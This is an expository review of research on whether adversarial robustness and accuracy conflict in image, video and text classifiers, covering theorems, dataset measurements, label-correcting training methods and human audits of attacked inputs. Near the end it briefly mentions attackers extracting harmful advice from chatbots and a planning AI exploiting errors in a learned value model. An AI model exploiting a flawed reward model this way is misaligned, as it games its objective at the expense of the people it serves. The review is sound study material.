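Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unperturbed images, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could avoid this. If the classes lie far enough apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. But if many inputs lie close to a point where the correct label changes, no classifier can keep its answer constant around all of them and still be right. Researchers disagree partly about which case describes real images, and partly about what the correct label of a perturbed input is.

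### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument for an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. They found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed MNIST digits when training images were scarce, but reduced it when they used the whole dataset. To explain the loss, they constructed a distribution in which no amount of data could prevent it.

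The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p (0.95 in the paper's example) and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

If d is 10,000 and η is 2/√d, or 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time. Combining this average optimally with the strong feature raises accuracy to 99.2%.

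The attacker moves every weak feature by 2η, or 0.04, towards the other class. This gives them exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The strong feature hardly changes and keeps its sign, since reversing the sign would take a change of more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ then has

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier that is 99% accurate therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%.

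An attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a natural input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that gets the first kind right must therefore get the second kind wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of its class and the second only 5%, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this limit, with 95% ordinary and robust accuracy.

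Here the best predictor is much easier to change than the strong feature. Tramèr and colleagues described the opposite case, an overly robust feature that is harder to change than the label.

### Does the attack change the true class?

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack produces inputs that belong to the other class. For an input to count as an adversarial example, they require the original label to remain the most probable one under the data distribution. In their simplest example, every input of one class is at 0 and every input of the other is at ε. No classifier can label both classes correctly and still give the same answer everywhere within ε of each input, but moving an input from 0 to ε turns it into a normal member of the other class.

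The check on the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues uses an input whose strong feature was already wrong before the attack. After the attack, all of the input's features point to the other class, so the conclusion follows easily. But the strong feature is wrong in only 5% of inputs, and the objection also has to hold for the 95% where it is right.

The log-odds of the original class, ln[p(y | x) / p(−y | x)], settle the matter. A correct strong feature adds ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. When y is +1, each weak feature xᵢ adds 2ηxᵢ, and together they typically add 2dη², or 8. The totals are

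before the attack: 2.9 + 8 = 10.9

after the attack: 2.9 − 8 = −5.1

The attack lowers the probability of the original class from more than 99.99% to about 0.6%. Tsipras and colleagues suggest a slightly larger mean of 3/√d, so that the weak features alone are over 99% accurate. With that mean, the log-odds after the attack are about −15, which is a probability of about three in ten million.

Not every input is typical, because the contribution of the weak features has a standard deviation of 4. With η at 2/√d, the full reversal makes the wrong label the most probable one for about 90% of inputs. The two standards rank three classifiers differently, and the strong feature alone falls from first place to last:

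| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Matches the original label after it | Matches the most probable class after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 15% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 92% |
| Most probable class | 99.2% | 10% | 100% |

A Bayes classifier always returns the most probable class, so it can't have adversarial examples under Stutz and colleagues' definition where that class is defined. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* likewise concludes that a Bayes classifier has none if the data cover the whole domain, but may have some if they don't.

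The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Suppose the attacker moves the weak features by only η, half the distance. Their average then carries no information about the class, but for a typical input the strong feature still makes the original class 95% likely. A classifier that uses only the average is right half the time, and many of its errors are mistakes whether they are judged against the original label or the more probable class.

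### If the label is the one people see

Tsipras and colleagues could reply that the attack represents a change too small for people to notice, so the correct label is the one people see. In the toy distribution, people would then look only at the strong feature. The attack would not change their answer, and the most probable class would be the wrong standard for the perturbed input.

This reply implies that the perturbation preserves the true label, but it also weakens the case that accuracy conflicts with robustness. If people go by the strong feature and it matches the dataset label only 95% of the time, people disagree with 5% of the dataset's labels. A classifier needs the weak features only to predict those labels. If the dataset instead contained the labels people see, p, the probability that the strong feature matches the label, would be 1. The strong feature alone would then give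 100% accuracy with or without an attack, and the theorem would not limit robust accuracy.

Something like this may happen on real benchmarks. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks score higher than people on some of them, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the conflict is between agreeing with people and predicting the labels in a particular dataset.

The conflict is harder to dismiss when the label is a fact about the world. Suppose the input is a scan and y records whether the patient has a disease. Tampering with the scan doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, so the original label stays correct however the scan looks. If many faint patterns carry information about the disease, a doctor has to choose between using them and being safe from someone who can alter them. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their objection depends on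 their definition and that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

### When the best possible classifier is vulnerable

A toy distribution can show that a conflict is possible, but not whether one exists for images. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, came closer to answering this for images by generating realistic ones for which they could calculate the most probable class exactly. They fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the photographs or digits in each class, then drew new images from these mixtures. This produced 12 two-class datasets of faces, such as smiling versus not smiling, and three of digits.

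The best possible classifier is provably robust under certain conditions of symmetry. In the simplest case, both classes are round clouds of points with the same width, which is small compared with the distance between their centres. The boundary lies halfway between the centres, so for almost every point, a perturbation must be at least about half that distance to change the classification, regardless of the number of dimensions.

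The best classifier is vulnerable when one class varies extremely little in some direction and the other does not. Suppose both classes are centred on 0 in that direction, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The first class is more probable only within about 0.03 of the centre. An attacker can move any member of the first class out of that range with a tiny change, and the classifier will then assign it to the second class, because even a small distance from the centre is strong evidence for that class.

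The experiments matched the theory. On a symmetric dataset of male and female faces, changing the best classifier's answer took an average l2 perturbation of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. Richardson and Weiss then added a broad, noisy component to each class, which created the asymmetry. The average fell to 0.9, and the altered faces looked almost the same as the originals.

They counted any change of prediction as a successful attack. Since the classifier always returns the most probable class, each successful attack also changed which class was most probable. People would still see the same face, so the two standards for the true label, human perception and the most probable class, give different labels even when the classifier is optimal.

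Ordinary convolutional networks were vulnerable on all 15 symmetric datasets, although a robust and accurate classifier existed for each. On the smiling-face dataset, a perturbation of 0.86 was enough to change the network's answer, compared with 3.14 for the best classifier. Making the network wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did training on up to a million images. Changing the answer of a support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that looks for a boundary far from the training examples, took a perturbation of 2.23 on the same data. The network's weakness therefore came from how it learned. However, the researchers made the symmetric datasets to satisfy the conditions for robustness, so these results don't show that natural photographs satisfy them.

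### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, look for limits that apply to every classifier. Their images are points in a cube with sides of length 1, and they assume that the density of each class never exceeds some bound U. Pick a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

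1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, if a region fills at least half the cube, nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance of it. The region where the classifier does not output "cat" fills at least half the cube, so if cat images were spread throughout the cube, almost all of them would be close to that region. For a class spread evenly, U is 1 and the probability is at least 99.97% at ε = 1.

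The theorem covers every way of dividing up the cube, including the labelling oracle's. If people assigned at most half the cube to such a class, nearly every member would lie close to an image with a different true label. The theorem therefore limits how far apart spread-out classes can be, and even a classifier that makes no mistakes would count as vulnerable.

Real images are far from evenly spread, and the guarantee weakens very quickly as they become more concentrated. Suppose a CIFAR-10 class fills a cube with sides half as long as the full cube's, in 3,072 dimensions. Its density is 2^3,072, or about 10^925, and the formula gives a positive probability only when ε is above about 18, compared with the usual l2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Under the l-infinity norm, the same formula applies with ε below 1, and at 8/255 the result is negative even for a perfectly even class.

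Shafahi and colleagues also show that having more pixels does not by itself make a classifier more vulnerable. If every MNIST pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the l2 size of the image and the l2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier both grow by a factor of b. MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10, but networks trained on it were much harder to fool than networks trained on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class. They conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed, because the limits depend on the data, the attacker and the norm.

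Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a classifier can be robust only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose a classifier assigns a class to a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. The points at least 0.01 from the ball's edge form a smaller ball of radius 0.99, which has 0.99^3,072 of the volume, or about 4 parts in 10^14. If the classifier is robust at 0.01, nearly all the images of that class must lie in the smaller ball.

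Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own region and the regions are far enough apart. Concentration alone doesn't guarantee one, because two classes could lie in the same small region.

Their counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable uses the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a chosen point, measured along the surface, with all distances up to 0.1 equally likely. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of the first class has no upper bound, so the corresponding theorem for spheres guarantees nothing here. A classifier with its boundary at 0.1 is robust for most inputs. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can reach the boundary from only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second, so the robust error is about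 5% if the classes are equally common.

The two results are compatible because one covers spread-out classes and the other covers concentrated ones. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are concentrated, partly because people classify them robustly. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that people's labels stay the same within the perturbation limit.

### How far apart are the images in a dataset?

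In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If the smallest distance is more than 2ε, the l-infinity balls of radius ε around images with different labels do not overlap. The table includes SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet restricted to some of its classes.

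| Dataset | Limit ε | Twice the limit | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The researchers first had to remove a few bad examples. On SVHN, they removed three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. They also used a lower perturbation limit on MNIST than the usual 0.3, but the gaps between classes are wide enough for 0.3 too.

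Yang and colleagues use these gaps to construct a classifier that gives any point the class of the nearest known image. If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an image moved by less than r is still closer to its original position than to any image of another class, so its classification stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a special type of two-layer network can represent such a classifier, with certified robustness on the whole dataset.

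So a perfectly accurate and robust classifier of the dataset exists. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict seen in practice results from current training methods, and their experiments suggest that poor generalisation is a cause. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the best test result from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

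But the construction requires knowing the test images' labels in advance, and a gap between samples need not reflect a gap between the classes. The classes in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, as Yang and colleagues point out, because bell curves never reach zero. Yet a sample of 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each would look well separated. At least one of the noisy features nearly always differs by a large amount, so the closest two inputs of different classes would typically be more than 4 apart. The attack only needs to change each feature by up to 0.04, and no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the whole distribution, unless one assumes that the datasets represent it well.

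The measurements also contain no information about the correct labels of inputs between the images. The constructed classifier changes its answer halfway between the nearest images of two classes, but people may change theirs much closer to one of them. On MNIST, the gap of 0.737 would allow perfect robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Within that limit, people using a pixel editor were able to change the label readers gave for 26% of the digits. The constructed classifier would keep its original answer on all of these edited images, so it would be wrong somewhere in the norm ball of at least a quarter of the digits even though its robust error would be zero.

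### Which part of the conflict remains?

A recent theorem divides the effect of an attack into two parts. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's robust error with the ordinary error of the best possible classifier. Call the difference R. Let E be the classifier's ordinary excess error, which is how much more often it is wrong on unperturbed inputs than the best possible classifier. Let B be its boundary susceptibility, the share of inputs for which its prediction changes somewhere within the limit. For two classes,

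(E + B) / 2 ≤ R ≤ E + B

The proof considers one input at a time. If the classifier predicts the same class throughout the norm ball around the input, an attack does not increase its error. If it predicts both classes within the ball, the attacker can always find a point where the prediction differs from the label, so the robust error at that input is 1. The best possible classifier is wrong there at most half the time, so the robust error exceeds the best possible error by between 1/2 and 1.

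Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability that an input belongs to class B equals its value. The best threshold is 0.5, which gives an error of 25%. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.1 can change the classifier's answer on every input between 0.4 and 0.6, which raises the error to 36%. Moving the threshold increases the error under attack further. An attacker can't change the output of a classifier that always gives the same answer, but that classifier is wrong 50% of the time. Knowing the distribution exactly therefore doesn't remove the extra 11 percentage points of error. If the attacker can shift inputs by more than about 0.21, always giving the same answer produces a lower error under attack than the 0.5 threshold.

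When perturbations are limited to 0.1, accuracy and robustness do not conflict here, since the same threshold is best for both. A conflict arises when the most probable class changes back and forth, as when a narrow stretch of class B lies inside the territory of class A. An accurate classifier changes its answer there, but this exposes the inputs near both edges to attack. In one of the cases that Zhang, Peng and Yang analyse, following a stretch of width h reduces the ordinary error by an amount proportional to h², while the added susceptibility is proportional to the perturbation limit ε. A robust classifier would therefore ignore stretches much narrower than √ε, although an accurate one would follow them.

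They prove that, for some ranges of ε, no learning method can achieve the best possible rate of improvement on both measures across all the distributions they consider. The conflict can be mild. In their example, with n training inputs, the difference R shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8) if the method can give up some accuracy, and n^(−1/3) if it can't. Ignoring constant factors, the second is less than twice the first even for a million inputs. Choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers may also help, since *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that classifiers with the lowest possible robust error can differ in ordinary accuracy.

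The limit on how far any classifier can reduce E and B depends on having data close to the boundary on both sides. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume a positive density throughout the cube and measure perturbations in the l2 norm. If a gap wider than 2ε separated the classes, a classifier with its boundary in the middle of the gap could have zero E and zero B.

They also keep the original label fixed. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, robust error therefore counts a change in the classifier's answer as a mistake, even though the most probable class changes at the same point. For the best possible classifier, B is the share of inputs that lie within ε of a real change of class.

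The human experiments on MNIST suggest that a classifier that agreed with people on every possible image would have to change its answer within 0.3 of at least roughly 26% of digits. Its robust accuracy at that limit could be no higher than about 74%, although the samples were small. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3% at the same limit. At 0.4, the classifier that agreed with people could score no more than about 12%, while the certified network has a proven robust accuracy of 87%.

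## How can training and evaluation allow for changed labels?

Robust error and adversarial training both assign an image's label to every point in its norm ball. Some researchers have tried to correct these labels during training, and others check them during evaluation. All of these methods need a substitute for the labelling oracle, and each method's weaknesses come mostly from its substitute.

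### Copied labels as label noise

Wrong labels in a training set are called label noise. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that adversarial training creates label noise even when few images change class outright. Suppose 1,000 identical photographs certainly show a frog, and an attack lowers the probability of "frog" to 90% for each. If someone drew labels from the new probabilities, about 100 would name another animal. Adversarial training labels all 1,000 as frogs, which amounts to 10% label noise, although "frog" is still the most probable class for every image.

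Their theorem gives a lower limit on the noise. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it has the form

share of wrong labels ≥ aε(1 − q) − bε²

Here q is the average probability of the assigned label on the clean images, and a and b depend on how sharply the class probabilities change between nearby images. The bound rises with ε at first, and it is higher when the clean images are ambiguous. Once ε exceeds a(1 − q)/b, the right side is negative and the bound is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that every perturbed image has a true probability for each class, but the data distribution does not define these probabilities outside its support.

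Label noise could explain robust overfitting, in which the robust error on test images starts to rise if adversarial training goes on too long. To test this, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept their original labels, and trained a new network on them with standard training. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation limit was large, such as 16/255. It did not overfit on clean images or on images with random noise of up to 80/255. The noise size was chosen to make the task about equally hard, so damaging the images is not enough by itself to cause the effect.

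This fits the explanation but does not measure the noise, since nobody asked people what the attacked images showed. The attack may have changed the class probabilities under the data distribution without changing which animal people would see.

The proposed remedy replaces the inherited label with a mixture:

new label = λ × (an earlier robust network's prediction on the perturbed image) + (1 − λ) × (inherited label)

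The method first adjusts the confidence of the earlier network's predictions, and it chooses λ automatically (0.8 on CIFAR-10). With ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%. With the new labels, it peaked at 49.05% and ended at 48.80%, and clean accuracy at the peak rose from 82.67% to 84.26%. These scores still use inherited labels, so they show that softer labels help a network generalise, but not that it agrees better with people about images whose class has changed.

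*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) changes the training objective itself. The motive is a paradox: under the usual robust error, the true class probabilities are not the best possible answer. Take again the inputs between 0 and 1 whose probability of belonging to class B equals their value. At 0.55, a perfect model answers 55%. But an attacker with a limit of 0.1 can reach 0.55 from 0.45, and the usual objective then compares the model's 55% with the 45% that was correct at the starting point. The revised objective, called self-consistent robust error or SCORE, makes the comparison at the perturbed input x′:

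usual objective: compare p_model(y | x′) with p_data(y | x)

SCORE: compare p_model(y | x′) with p_data(y | x′)

Under SCORE, a model that reproduces the true probabilities has no error anywhere in the norm ball. SCORE resembles the error-region definition but uses probabilities instead of a single true class. Both need labels for perturbed inputs, and those labels are missing.

### Training at larger limits

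Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, try to treat a perturbed image according to the label people would give it. An image in the norm ball is oracle-invariant if people would keep the original label and oracle-sensitive if they would change it. Unlike the invariance and sensitivity adversarial examples of Tramèr and colleagues, these categories do not depend on any model's prediction. Ideally, a classifier would keep its prediction on oracle-invariant images and switch to people's new label on oracle-sensitive ones. If no label fits an image, the classifier's prediction would not matter.

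On CIFAR-10, they assume that every perturbation within 8/255 is imperceptible and preserves the label, although the later human study found exceptions. At 32/255, many attacks change the true class. They aim for robustness at 16/255, where only some attacked images look like another class.

Ordinary methods do badly at that limit. Raising the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method from 81.1% to 64.9%. TRADES, a later method that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images, lost only five points of clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1%. The researchers attribute these drops to conflicting training signals, because a perturbed frog may look partly like a deer but keeps the label "frog" in training.

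Their own method works as follows:

1. The attack limit is 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then grows steadily to 16/255.
2. Until the limit reaches 12/255, the network learns to give a perturbed image the same prediction as the clean one.
3. Beyond 12/255, every other step uses an image meant to be oracle-sensitive. The program attacks the network at a limit of 16/255 or more, then trims the perturbation to the current limit. The network's target for the trimmed image is α times its prediction on the clean image plus (1 − α) times its prediction on the untrimmed one.
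4. The remaining steps use images meant to be oracle-invariant. The attack looks for a mistake while keeping the image perceptually close to the original, and the network learns to keep its clean prediction.

As an example of the third step, suppose the network gives the clean image 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and the strongly perturbed image 20% for "frog" and 70% for "deer". If α is 0.8, the target is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer", which allows the prediction to shift partly towards "deer".

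Addepalli and colleagues categorize each image by the kind of attack used and replace the oracle's answer with the network's own prediction, without having people label any of the images. They justify this by noting that strong attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that look like the new class. But robust networks and people often disagree, so the target may move towards "deer" for an image that everyone would call a frog.

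The table compares the method with AWP, then the leading method that used no extra training data. The last column shows results against two attacks, Square and Ray-S, which search by trial and error. The researchers think these attacks mostly produce oracle-invariant images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Square and Ray-S, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
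| Smaller, AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.23% | 27.20% |
| Smaller, oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.05% | 29.56% |
| Larger, AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 23.11% | 30.87% |
| Larger, oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 26.57% | 35.31% |

The method improves robust accuracy at both limits with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The contribution of its oracle-aligned steps, the mixed targets and the perceptual term, is harder to judge. When the researchers removed them from the smaller network's training, clean accuracy fell to 77.16%, but robust accuracy at 16/255 under another strong attack rose from 22.73% to 24.93%. The network trained without these steps therefore keeps the original label on more of the attacked images. If people would still give the extra images that label, the steps reduced robustness. If not, the network trained with them is better despite its lower score. Robust accuracy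 cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that every attacked image keeps its original label.

### Smaller limits, cleaned test sets and perceptual distances

For evaluation, the cheapest remedy is a smaller limit. It requires no new labels, but it leaves more label-preserving changes untested.

Setting a separate limit for each image would sacrifice less. Addepalli and colleagues inspected attacked images and concluded that low-contrast images change class at smaller limits than high-contrast ones. This may be because an attacker can raise one pixel by ε and lower its neighbour by ε, which changes the difference between them by 2ε. At ε = 16/255, this can erase an edge of 32/255, but an edge of 100/255 would keep about two thirds of its strength. The oracle-aligned networks also had their largest advantage over AWP on high-contrast images, as one would expect if more attacks on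 those images preserve the class.

Contrast is easy to compute but can mislead. A picture of a pale cat in front of a sharp black fence has high contrast, but the fence doesn't make the cat's outline any harder to change. Locally adaptive limits based on distances between labelled images have a different weakness, because people may see a new class well before the halfway point between two images.

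Researchers could also keep the usual limit and remove attacked images that people judge invalid. In the 2024 CIFAR-10 study, this would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% (7,371 of 9,273 images). People check only the images that fooled the network, which makes the labelling manageable but means the correction can only raise the score. An excessively invariant network makes its mistakes by keeping its prediction when the true label changes, and the test still counts those images as successes. For the certified MNIST network, the check would remove few images and leave nearly all of the errors counted as successes.

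Which images are removed also depends on the model attacked, so two networks end up with different test sets. Testing every network on the same labelled set of attacked images would make the scores comparable, but attacks designed for one network are usually weaker against another.

Perceptual distances are meant to measure how different two images look, rather than how much their pixel values differ. A common one, LPIPS, compares the internal values that a neural network computes for the two images. It takes more computation than a norm, and its quality depends on that network. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS based on AlexNet, an ordinary network, failed to separate oracle-invariant from oracle-sensitive images, while a version based on an adversarially trained network could. But that version may well miss the same changes as a classifier trained in a similar way. Even a good measure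 of visual difference may not show whether an image's class has changed.

### Asking people each time

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard procedure for human checks and applies it to six attacks with no norm limit. Three of the attacks recolour a photograph, and three alter it with a diffusion model. All six target an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and identify the altered image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), along with six extra images used to check their attention. Of 599 people invited, 346 completed the study and passed the checks, giving 17,300 ratings each for real and attacked images.

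The statistical test matters as much as the sample. If a study finds no significant difference between real and attacked images, the attack may be unnoticeable, or the study may be too small to detect a difference. SCOOTER therefore passes an attack only if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by less than 0.2. Simulations based on the first three experiments indicated that 50 participants per attack were enough for stable averages.

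| Attack | Success against the network | Real images, people | Attacked images, people | Attacked images, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
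| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 |

Every attack failed. Even the smallest gap between real and attacked images, 1.11 points for AdvPP, is more than five times the permitted difference.

The last column shows the risk of using a model as judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to people's ratings for several attacks, but it negatively rated only 29% of the AdvPP images, which were also the hardest for people. A model judge may therefore fail on the images that most need a judge. GPT-4o would cost about $4.90 to rate 2,966 images, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack. Automatic quality measures did worse than GPT-4o. A combined ranking from eight of them put Natural Color Fool first, although people gave its images the lowest ratings.

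SCOOTER's raters judge whether an image looks modified, not what it shows. The researchers describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, so some may have changed class, but we can't tell how many from the ratings.

The same kind of panel could name each image's class instead. SCOOTER pays £9 an hour, and a session of about 100 images takes roughly 18 minutes. At that rate, collecting ten labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images after an attack would cost about £2,700, plus the cost of participants who fail the checks. That seems affordable for one network and one attack. Having people label images during the attack would cost far more, since Square tries 5,000 to 10,000 versions of every image.

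### Audits in which nearly every label survived

Two benchmarks from 2026 checked samples of altered inputs and found that most labels were still correct. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about videos. For each kind of alteration, three people who did not know the official answers checked 200 altered videos. They decided whether the question could still be answered and, if so, chose an answer.

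Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. They altered mathematical solutions by adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, or inserting words such as "clearly". Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions.

| Alteration | Question still answerable, or reasoning still valid | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
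| Video: compression | 99.5% | 100% |
| Video: garbled subtitles | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Video: random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Video: motion blur | 100% | 99.5% |
| Video: adversarial noise | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Video: misleading captions | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Solution: redundant steps | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| Solution: reordered steps | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Solution: confident wording | 98.9% | 99.8% |

The video figures for unchanged answers count only questions that were still answerable. For misleading captions, multiplying the answerable rate by the unchanged-answer rate gives 88.8%, so about one altered video in nine failed one of the two checks. Some of those failures may be human mistakes. If a video shows a door opening but the caption says it is closing, a viewer who trusts the caption will choose the wrong answer, even though the event is the same.

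Reordering was the least reliable change to the solutions, mainly because the program sometimes misidentified which steps depended on others. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions that the annotators found. But the main test used 4,687 solutions, each of which could be altered in three ways, so annotators didn't check most of the altered versions, and some invalid reorderings probably remain.

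These high rates are compatible with the much lower ones for handmade MNIST digits and for the CIFAR-10 images that fooled a robust network. The audits examined typical results of operations that the researchers chose because they should preserve the answer, while the MNIST editors were trying to change what people saw. If one perturbation in a million changed the class, a random sample of 200 would almost certainly contain none, but a search for one might still succeed. The adversarial noise in the videos did come from a search, but it targeted three visual encoders with no stated adversarial training, and attacks on ordinary networks rarely change the class people see. The CIFAR-10 rate is also low partly because it covers only the images that fooled the network, not the whole test set.

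INFACT also tests for excessive invariance by altering videos in ways meant to invalidate the original answer. It shuffles or reverses the frames of videos in which order matters, then measures how often a model changes an answer that had been correct. On questions about world knowledge, eight of the 14 models never changed a correct answer. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 72% of the time.

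Such a test doesn't require searching a norm ball for changed labels, because the alteration is meant to change them. That assumption also needs checking, but the published human check covered only the alterations meant to preserve answers. For example, some questions ask whether the steps of a repair are in the right order. If the steps were already out of order, shuffling the frames would leave "incorrect" as the right answer, and a model that kept it would be counted as insensitive unless the researchers had excluded such videos. A model also gets credit for any new answer, right or wrong.

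### Text and judgements of value

Text has no agreed equivalent to a limit of 8/255 on pixel changes. Changing one letter turns "the film is now good" into "the film is not good", while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Many attacks on text classifiers therefore swap words for supposed synonyms and use another model to check that the new sentence is similar enough to the original.

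In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that the changes made by two such attacks often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they used human surveys to set stricter similarity thresholds and added a stricter grammar check, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had therefore come from changes that people would not accept. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people and concluded that existing attacks were impractical wherever people read the text.

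Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that research on large language models has made these difficulties worse. Progress was slow even on small image perturbations, where a program can check both the size limit and the model's prediction. The newer problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. For example, when an attacker tries to get harmful advice from a chatbot, someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful and whether it would be useful.

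The computer engineer Wei Dai objects to copying labels when the labels are ratings of how good a situation or an action is. Suppose an AI system searches for the plan that a learned model rates most highly. The model may be accurate on ordinary plans but badly wrong about the strange ones found by an enormous search. Adversarial training would require a description of what the attacker may do, but the attacker here is the search, which might have to be allowed to do anything. It would also require correct labels, and Dai argues that we cannot assume a situation deserves the same rating as a nearby one that people have rated. For example, two plans for a medical trial might differ only in whether the patients consent, and the distance between the documents would not show how much that difference matters.

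Asking people to rate each new situation would avoid copying labels, but Dai expects this to be slow and expensive because current models need so many examples. He also worries that human judgements of value may have adversarial examples of their own, citing experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. Shihab and colleagues could use algebra software to check final answers to mathematical problems, whatever a reader thought of the reasoning, but no comparable check exists for how good a situation is.
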